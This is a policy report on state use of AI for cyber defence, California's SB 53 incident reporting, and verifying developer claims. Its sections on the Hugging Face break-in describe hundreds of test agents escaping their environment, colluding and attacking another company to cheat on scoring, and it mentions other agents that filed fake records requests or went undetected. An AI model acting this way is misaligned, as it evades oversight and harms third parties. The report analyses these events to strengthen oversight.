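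Someone then has to reproduce each finding on a test copy. A model can convincingly describe a flaw that no attacker could reach, or report the same mistake ten times in different places. The most encouraging figure on false alarms is in OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the response team for EU institutions used several frontier models to review 27 software projects, and the maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. OpenAI, which supplied some of the models, does not report how many findings the reviewers discarded before the maintainers saw them. A state team will probably see a lower rate on its first scan.

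Poland's national response team carefully checked the flaws it found with help from OpenAI's models. Its researchers tested their findings, six flaws in software from the network equipment maker MikroTik, on real systems before working with the company on disclosure. After MikroTik released fixes, the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

The team should rank confirmed flaws by how easily an attacker could reach them, what the attacker would gain, and whether anyone is already exploiting them. A model given only the code can't do this well. It may rate a flaw critical even though the program runs on a machine with no network connection, or rate a flaw moderate even though it is on the login page for unemployment benefits. Staff who know the systems should correct the ranking, and they shouldn't fix the easy flaws first just to reduce the number of open flaws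 faster.

The model can draft a patch, but someone who understands the system must review it, because a small change to a benefits program can alter people's payments without anyone noticing. The CSIS report also cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. If a contractor maintains the system, the contractor has to make the change, and the state may have to pay for it. If the flaw is in a commercial product, the state has to report it privately to the maker and reduce its own exposure while it waits for a fix.

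Finally, the team repeats the original attack on the patched system, checks that everything else still works, and scans the new code. The scan should preferably use a different model, since the one that wrote the patch may repeat its mistake. The team also has to confirm that the patch reached every copy of the system, because it can easily close a case after fixing the test copy but not the live server.

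### When findings outpace repairs

Most of these steps need staff, and local governments have very few security employees. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) reports that 80% of local government respondents to a 2024 survey had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A model can review code continuously, but those employees have to check its findings on top of their other work.

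Suppose a state team uses a model to find 60 possible flaws a week. The team can check 25 of them, of which 20 prove genuine, and it can fix 10.

| | Each week | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Findings the model reports** | 60 | 720 |
| **Findings the team checks** | 25 | 300 |
| **Checked findings that are genuine** | 20 | 240 |
| **Flaws the team fixes** | 10 | 120 |
| **Findings still unchecked** | 35 more | 420 |
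| **Genuine flaws still waiting for a fix** | 10 more | 120 |

After 12 weeks the team has closed 120 ways into the state's systems, but it still has 540 unfinished items. If the unchecked findings are genuine at the same rate as the checked ones, 456 real flaws remain, and the team would need about 46 more weeks to fix them even if it stopped scanning. Those flaws existed before the scan, but the team now has a file describing them that an attacker could steal.

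Ranking findings by severity lets a team fix many more of the serious flaws. Glasswing partners and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found at least 134,500 vulnerabilities, of which more than 33,000, about a quarter, were rated high or critical. If a quarter of the genuine flaws in the example are serious, the model finds 144 serious ones in 12 weeks. A team that fixes flaws in the order they arrive would fix about 30 of those. If the team can tell which flaws are serious and always fixes them first, it could fix 120, leaving 24.

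Giving programmers an AI assistant would help only modestly. Anthropic cited a four-week pilot with 34 developers at 10 Utah agencies, in which 71% reported saving at least 20 hours, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. If they saved 20 hours over the whole pilot, that is five hours a week. A team that put all of this time into repairs might fix 11 or 12 flaws a week instead of 10.

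A state in this position should scan one system at a time and pause when serious findings start to accumulate. It can use the remaining credits to draft and test patches. It should also ask whether it still needs the system, because switching off an unused website removes all its flaws.

### The evidence so far

Anthropic's best-known claim of success with a state is that one security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. StateScoop attributed the claim to the company and did not name the state. It was probably California, because Anthropic's Kyla Guru gave legislators there a similar figure in August. The California Governor's Office (2026) confirmed that the state's technology department and Cal OES use Claude to scan, sort and patch state code, but gave no figures.

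The number 40 therefore comes only from the company selling the product. Neither Anthropic nor California has disclosed how serious the flaws were, how many findings were false alarms, or how many flaws the state has fixed. It is also unclear whether the state already knew about some of them, or what an ordinary scanning tool would have found in the same code. Forty flaws that let strangers read benefit records would be alarming, but a conventional scanner could routinely find forty outdated settings on an internal test machine in an afternoon. The claim makes it plausible that a state team can get useful results quickly, but it is very little evidence of how much safer the state became.

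Anthropic also said that a state team had used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days. Business Today noted that nobody had independently verified this. The significance of the time saved depends heavily on whether "respond" meant isolating one computer or getting a whole agency working again.

The figures from Glasswing are stronger evidence that the models find real flaws. Partners verified at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, though Anthropic compiled the total. The partners used Mythos models and include some of the world's best-staffed technology companies, so a county with Opus 4.8 and one technician will not get comparable results.

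OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, announced a pilot on 3 September 2026 that could fill some of these gaps. State and local governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes, regions and levels of skill are to use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm, rank and help fix flaws (Center for Internet Security, 2026). The first group, which includes people who defend water systems, gets training and hands-on help. CIS and OpenAI also promised to publish guidance, lessons and recommendations for other governments.

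No results from the pilot appear to be public as of early December. The two organisations did not announce how many governments would take part, when the pilot would end or how they would measure success. CIS is both a partner in the pilot and the main source of future evidence about it, and it signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. More than 150 organisations signed that letter, so CIS's signature isn't strong evidence of bias, but an outside evaluator would make good results more convincing. To be useful to other states, the final report should give the number of findings, confirmed flaws and fixes, the staff hours each step took, and the results of participants that dropped out.

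OpenAI has also described earlier work with states and utilities after attacks on water systems. Teams used its credits and technical help to review code, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. OpenAI did not name the teams or say how many flaws they found. The CSIS report found that, across the field, the strongest results for AI defence still come from pilots and controlled settings rather than wide use.

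### Relying on a company the state oversees

Free credits may make a state more dependent on the developer that provides them. Staff learn one company's tools and build their routines around its templates, and when the credits run out the state either pays or starts again. Anthropic's offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user was due to expire on 31 October 2026, and its new agreement charges by use, with a 40% discount that states can also get. By the time a state's credits run out, the developer that provided them may also be reporting incidents to the state or answering questions from its attorney general. An official whose team depends on the company's goodwill might hesitate to ask the hardest questions.

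The usual reply, that states have no other way to get these tools, is mostly true. States are short of money, and even a well-funded state can't train its own frontier model. Waiting is also risky. *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June that models with powerful hacking abilities could become widely available within six to twelve months, including to criminals. Anthropic benefits when customers believe this, but its release of Fable 5 that month made the forecast hard to dismiss.

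This is a good argument for accepting help, but not for accepting it from only one company. Two large developers are offering similar services at a discount, and most of the procedure above works with either company's model. For office work, the California Department of Technology has already built Poppy, an assistant that gives state employees several companies' models through one state-managed platform, according to the department's *Poppy* (2026). A security team could likewise keep its code, findings and instructions in its own systems and send the same job to either model. It could check that the backup works by running one small scan with the second model every few months.

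The state should also ask what might interrupt the service. When California negotiated its contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk. The state's chief information officer, Chris Given, told Politico that the label "just didn't come up" (The Next Web, 2026). Even if California had good reason to disagree with the Pentagon, it needed to know whether the dispute could affect its access, particularly after the shutdown of Fable 5 that June.

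Several contract terms would reduce the risk of dependence:

- **No minimum spending and no exclusivity.** OpenAI's federal agreement, which states can use, has no minimum order or spending commitment, according to GSA, the federal purchasing agency. The state should also keep the right to use a competitor on the same systems.
- **A known price after the credits end.** The contract should fix the rate in advance and stop the service at a spending limit, so that a long scan can't produce a surprise bill.
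- **Ownership of the work.** The state should own the findings, patches and instructions its staff write, and be able to export them in a format that other tools can read.
- **Limits on data.** The company should not train models on the state's code. It should delete findings by a fixed date and tell the state promptly about any breach.
- **Notice of changes.** The company should warn the state before it withdraws or replaces a model or tightens its filters. A federal order may make this impossible.
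- **Freedom to speak.** The state should be able to publish results, including bad ones, and the company should need permission to use the state's name in advertising.
- **No effect on oversight.** The contract should expressly preserve the company's duty to report incidents and the state's power to investigate, regulate and sue.

Small governments have little chance of negotiating these terms with OpenAI or Anthropic themselves. A state can negotiate for them by writing one agreement that its counties and cities can join. California did this for price, and its local governments get the same discount on Claude as state agencies, along with free training, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). A county would gain more from such an agreement if it also included help installing the patches.

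## Receiving incident reports under state law

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report one. In a private briefing, by contrast, the developer chooses what to discuss, and a state that gets a poor answer can do little except buy from another company.

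A drawback of a legal duty is that a developer must report only what the statute describes, and its lawyers will read the text closely, whereas officials in a voluntary meeting can ask about anything. SB 53 covers so little that, by the state's own reading, OpenAI did not have to report the best-known AI security incident of 2026, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Who has to report in California

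AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later changes to the model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

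All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a penalty if they don't. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a far smaller share. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine would.

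SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The clause isn't limited to published documents, so a false answer about catastrophic risk in a private briefing might break the law. That gives a CISO another reason to write the answers down.

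Cities and counties can't add their own reporting rules. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore depends on what Cal OES receives and chooses to pass on.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report only four kinds of event:

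- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into answers), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count.

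A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, and the definition excludes harm that the model's contribution made little difference to.

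Legislators narrowed this definition to answer the bill's opponents. The committee's analysis lists the changes, one of which limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". An AI company could therefore lose control of a model for a week without having to report it if nobody was hurt, unless the deception clause applied. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the law's reporting threshold as high and mentioned only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. It omitted deception, the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm occurs.

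The same statute defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly in its whistleblower provisions, which protect employees who work on these risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general. Under those provisions, a theft of weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The broader definition doesn't change what the company must report.

### From the developer's report to the state's response

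A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police or a public safety agency rather than Cal OES. The developer can amend its report as it learns more.

Under the statute, the reporting form must cover four things:

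- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as critical
- a short and plain statement of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

The statute doesn't require the form to cover which organisations the incident affected, whether it is still going on, or what other organisations should look for in their own systems. Defenders need those facts most, so Cal OES should ask for them anyway. Many companies would probably answer, if only to avoid follow-up questions.

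Developers submit reports through a secure portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that issued the April bulletin on Mythos. The public can also use the portal, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. Cal OES must review every developer's report but can choose whether to review one from the public. A company attacked by someone else's model could also use the portal, but the law doesn't require Cal OES to act on its report.

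Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. "Appropriate state agencies" could include the department that runs California's computers, but counties, cities, other states and private companies aren't on the list. The same centre now offers California's public bodies free enrolment in MS-ISAC, so it has a good way to warn them. It would have to write a separate notice that tells them what to do without passing on the report itself.

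Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. They are much better protected than a developer's answers in a briefing, because the state can withhold a report without showing that it is a trade secret or that secrecy serves the public interest. But California can't exempt documents from federal records law, so a copy sent to a federal agency would need its own protection under the Freedom of Information Act.

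SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES demand documents, interview a developer's staff or order a company to fix anything. If a report is vague, the office can ask for more detail and refer the matter to the attorney general. It can't easily check whether a company has left something out, except by comparing the report with accounts from whistleblowers, victims and journalists.

Cal OES may also let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A company that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law, even if the standard was otherwise voluntary. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is a poor candidate, since the auditors' reports it calls for go to a company's own board. The federal Super Intelligence Force is reviewing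 incident reporting and might recommend a more suitable standard.

### Summaries of internal risk

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and reports to Cal OES in writing. Companies use their newest models for months before the public sees them, so the state could learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident occurs.

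Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from records requests. According to the committee's analysis, the legislature removed an earlier requirement to publish these risk assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's summaries from before July 2026 mentioned that its test agents might get out.

A summary also depends on the quality of the underlying assessment, and it would omit any risk the company's safety staff never considered, such as agents in separate tests working together. Cal OES could use the quarterly schedule to ask each developer the same few questions about recent tests, including which safeguards were off and whether any agent had reached the internet. The statute doesn't require the companies to answer, but the questions would at least reach the people who know the answers.

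### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties for repeat violations three times as high as California's. Amendments in 2026 brought the act's definitions closer to those in SB 53.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
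|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | One of four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | A safety incident, which the amended Act defines much as California does |
| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| **Recipient** | Cal OES; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
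| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first American law to require outside safety auditors, and CalMatters describes both it and the RAISE Act as similar to SB 53. An official or company handling an Illinois incident should check the statute itself for the trigger, deadline and penalty, since New York's law shows how far "similar" laws can differ on timing.

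A developer with customers in several states will probably prepare one report in time for the shortest deadline and send it to all of them. From January, California may therefore get some reports within 72 hours without changing its own law. This would help only with incidents that meet the definitions of a reportable incident, which matter more than the deadlines.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

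On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the intrusion unlike anything the company had seen before. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers and moved to contain them.

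OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack before the end of the month. It said that its models had reached the internet without human direction, from a test environment that should have been cut off, and had broken into Hugging Face to look for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

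According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the event didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The event fell outside the law because of what the agents did and the harm they caused. SB 53 doesn't exempt models that are unreleased or under test, and its incident form must record whether the company was using the model internally.

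**Stolen or altered weights.** Nobody has reported that the agents took or changed the weights of an OpenAI model. The clause also requires a death or an injury, and there was none.

The agents' conduct fits part of the definition of catastrophic harm quite well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The scale doesn't fit, since no account mentions anything close to 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The clause covers harm from a risk that has materialised, so a near miss doesn't qualify, even if the attack showed that such a disaster was possible.

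SB 53's loss-of-control clause covers only incidents that physically hurt someone, so it did not apply even though OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The clause is the best example of what the 2025 amendments changed, because an earlier draft did not require actual harm and might well have covered the break-in.

The deception clause is the hardest to rule out because it requires no injury. The exception for evaluations may not apply, since the July test measured hacking ability and wasn't obviously "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI. The agents also got past OpenAI's controls, and cheating on a test is arguably a way to deceive the people running it. But breaking through a barrier isn't the same as deceiving its owner, and most of the published accounts describe agents breaking through barriers. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased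 catastrophic risk", which the statute gives no way to measure. OpenAI could say that one break-in at a technology company is far less serious than 50 deaths. A critic could reply that several hundred agents joining an attack nobody ordered is the kind of evidence the clause is meant to cover.

The state's conclusion is clearly right for the three kinds of incident whose definitions require harm. Its conclusion on deception is reasonable given the published facts, but OpenAI's internal logs might support a different one. At California's hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's witness still could not classify the incident. If a company's specialists need more than three weeks to decide whether an event qualifies, the definition is hard to use in an emergency.

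### When a report would have been due

The table shows when a report would have been due under each limit if the break-in had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents.

| Limit | Where it applies | Report due | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **48 hours** | Proposed for California in November 2026 | 22 July | 9 |
| **72 hours** | New York, from January 2027 | 23 July | 10 |
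| **15 days** | California | 4 August | 22 |

California's 24-hour reporting deadline would have applied only if the agents had put someone in imminent physical danger, in which case it would have fallen on 21 July.

A report on 4 August would have given the state little information that wasn't already in the news. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion 19 days earlier, and OpenAI had admitted its part. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, and on 3 August Delangue had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A report on 22 July would have been much more useful, because Cal OES could have asked the other large developers that week whether their agents had done anything similar. Instead, Anthropic searched its logs on its own initiative and found its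 three cases.

A short deadline helps only after the company knows what happened. OpenAI took seven days from the end of the attack to identify its agents, even though the victim had noticed the attack and gone public. Other agents worked undetected for months, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In those cases, cutting the reporting time from 15 days to two would have made almost no difference, while better monitoring would have helped a great deal.

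The start of the reporting period can also cause disputes. Under SB 53, the period starts when the developer discovers a "critical safety incident", so a company could argue that it has discovered only a strange event until its lawyers decide that the event qualifies. Legislators could prevent this by starting the period when staff have good reason to believe that an agent has entered someone else's system. The first report could then be three sentences long, because SB 53 already lets the developer amend it later.

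### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI strongly opposed SB 1047, the tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Next Web reported that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against the bill. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law.

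OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

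This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and it requires no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. But it would probably not cover agents that escaped a test and moved around the internet without accessing anything confidential, or agents that attacked only their own developer. The fake public-records requests that Anthropic's agents filed in Virginia might not count either, since the state understood that the agents had accessed no sensitive information.

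OpenAI's August post proposed a duty to monitor, but a developer could comply, discover a break-in, and still not have to report the break-in to the state unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature had only days left in its session when OpenAI published the post. OpenAI later sent a letter with proposed amendments. The 15-day limit was still in the law in November.

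OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard. This could suit a company that would rather file one kind of report than several. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's dealings with the bill, said the strategy looked like normal federalism to him. He found OpenAI's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

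### Whether stricter rules protect large firms

Some critics suspect that OpenAI wants rules its rivals will struggle to afford. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposals would require competitors to spend much more on safety staff and monitoring, which could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar point a year earlier, when it argued against state rules by writing to Newsom that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot".

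OpenAI said that its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and computing power and had delayed its research. Such safeguards would be a heavier burden for a rival with less money, and a company that has already paid for a monitoring system loses little when the law requires everyone to have one.

Kimura also accepted that models this capable may need such protections, even if requiring them benefits OpenAI. Whether a rule harms small competitors depends mainly on whom it covers. SB 53's reporting duty applies only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which costs more than most start-ups can raise, and its penalties apply only to those with over $500 million in revenue. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model doesn't have to report incidents to Cal OES.

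The objection is also much stronger against monitoring than against reporting, because monitoring costs money every day, while a developer with no incidents has no reports to write. Legislators who worry about competition could require incident reports from every frontier developer and monitoring only from the large ones. They should also raise the computing threshold as training gets cheaper, or the law will gradually reach smaller companies. SB 53 already requires California's technology department to recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

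Another complaint is that OpenAI gets good publicity from admitting that its models are dangerous. The Next Web cites Business Insider reporter Pranav Dixit, who noted that the company can advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. The publicity may explain why OpenAI wrote the post, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether the amendment is a good idea.

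### Newsom's order and the November report

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. A governor can't change a statute by order, so he told the state's Government Operations Agency to work with Cal OES and national experts on recommendations for new legislation, due by 16 November. On incident reporting, the agency was to consider a definition of critical safety incidents that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covered those that large developers had recently reported. The other recommendations were to cover outside audits and a way to shut models down.

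The order was partly a reversal. CalMatters pointed out that SB 1047 had included some of what Newsom now wanted, and Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed the first. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and the summer's break-ins had alarmed voters. But the order's reasoning on reporting is sound. California had written its definition before anyone had seen several hundred agents join in an attack, and it then had a real case to test the wording against.

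The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists no current employee of a frontier developer among them.

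CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes recommendations that developers report more kinds of incident to government agencies, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Developers would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A state could check that figure regularly, without waiting for an accident, and use it to track how fast a company was handing its research over to its own models. Much of the report concerns the danger of that handover.

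Officials will need to set the threshold for the wider reporting duty carefully. If every blocked attempt to reach the internet counts, Cal OES will receive thousands of reports that nobody reads. Anthropic found only three real intrusions when it reviewed its test logs, and the governor's office speaks of dozens of recent incidents across the industry, a number Cal OES could handle. A sensible rule would require a report whenever an agent enters, changes or disables a system without its owner's permission, or escapes the environment its developer meant to keep it in. This would cover both a break-in at a hospital and an escape that did no harm.

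A 48-hour limit would also require changes at Cal OES, which would need someone available on weekends to read reports, who knows which agencies run the affected software and has the authority to warn them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls for the state to ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents. One of the thirteen now works for Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, so both organizations should have someone who understands the problem.

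None of the recommendations is law as of early December 2026. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risks, points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California can make a law effective immediately if two-thirds of each house agree, and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both. Wiblin argues that waiting even nine months might be too long. People who doubt that the need is so urgent could still support changing the reporting rules first, since those rules are much simpler than the plans for audits and shutdowns.

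### How many reports California has received

As of early December 2026, Cal OES has not published a count of the reports it has received. Its web page for the reporting portal gives no number. Its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a public list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, shows no filing yet.

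SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Readers may not learn much from it. If there has been only one incident, anonymising it will be difficult, because few companies train frontier models and journalists will guess which one was involved. If the report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to report, or the definition excluded the events that mattered. The Hugging Face break-in makes the last explanation quite likely.

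Cal OES could make the figures more useful by publishing how many reports came from developers and how many from the public, how many met the definition, and how long each took to arrive. It could also count the incidents that companies described voluntarily. None of these totals would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, and legislators will need them in January when they decide how far to widen the definition.

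## Checking what a developer says

Incident reports and answers in private briefings give the company's own account. Few states could afford a laboratory that tests frontier models, so their officials need other ways to check whether that account is true. They can start by asking who designed any test the company cites, what access the tester had, who paid for it, and who sees the full results.

As of early December 2026, the best public evidence comes from outside bodies that test models with the developer's permission. California has passed two laws to certify and register such bodies, but the schemes don't start until 2028 and 2029, and neither law requires developers to have their models tested. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

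### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence from least to most independent. No state yet has either of the last two kinds for a frontier model.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **A statement in a meeting** | What the company will commit to, including plans it has not published | Whether the statement is true |
| **A system card**, the developer's own safety report on a model | Which tests the company ran, the scores, and any weaknesses it admits | What the company left out, or whether anyone else would get the same scores |
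| **A test by an outside body, with access the company granted** | Whether a claim holds up when someone else designs the test | Anything the company kept from the tester |
| **A test by a body the state certifies** | The same, from a tester that met published standards | Whether the tester went easy on a customer, if the company chose and paid it |
| **A test the state assigns** | An answer to the state's own question, from a tester the company did not pick | Much at all, if the company can still limit access |

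A developer has little reason to invent a weakness, so an admission of one in a system card deserves more trust than a favorable claim.

Lack of access often limits an outside test more than lack of skill does. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* reports that METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model when evaluating it. That made the results hard to interpret. Officials can better judge the scores from any outside test if they first check what access the tester had.

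Independent evidence can also be irrelevant to a state's own systems. A CISO who wants to know whether a model can find flaws in a 20-year-old benefits system learns little from even an excellent test on modern web software. The state can check some of these claims itself. It could take 20 flaws that its staff have already fixed and never published, give the model the old code, and count how many it finds. This requires only a publicly available model and a few days of a programmer's time, but the state can't run this test on a model it isn't allowed to use.

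### Was Mythos Preview a large step?

Officials could have checked Anthropic's claim of a major jump in cyber capability against tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had to grant access to the model, but the institute designed the tests and published the results.

In April 2026 the institute reported on two kinds of test. One was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level exercises 73% of the time. No model could solve any exercise at that level before April 2025.

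The other test was closer to a real attack. The institute had built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished. The next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

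In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to complete.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it counts progress in failed attempts too. On that measure the model got six steps further than its predecessor, a big improvement but less dramatic than going from no successes to three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the corporate network by the end of April, so Anthropic was not the only developer with a model that could do this for long. In May the institute placed both models above the trend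 it had measured in earlier models.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no security staff or detection software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. The institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

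The vulnerability counts from Project Glasswing are a different kind of evidence because they come from real software. Anthropic compiled the total of 129,000 verified flaws, but its partners checked them and had little to gain by confirming flaws that didn't exist. The count therefore supports the claim that the model finds many real flaws.

It is much weaker evidence that the model was a large advance over older models. Well-staffed security teams were searching at the same time, using free credits, through code that nobody had searched so thoroughly before. An older model with the same money and staff might have found 20,000 of those flaws, or 100,000. Measuring the advance would require running both models on the same code at the same cost and comparing the confirmed findings. The institute did compare models, but on an artificial network. Together, the two sources make Anthropic's claim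 believable, and more so than either would alone.

The artificial network may be a more realistic stand-in for a county's network than it seems. Tennessee found that some local governments have no basic monitoring, and nobody there would notice an alarm overnight. A county like this should assume that an attacker with a comparable model could take over its whole network after stealing one password. It has good reason to divide its network, protect its administrators' accounts and pay for monitoring before it buys more advanced tools. The Glasswing count mostly means that more patches are coming, which makes monthly patching riskier.

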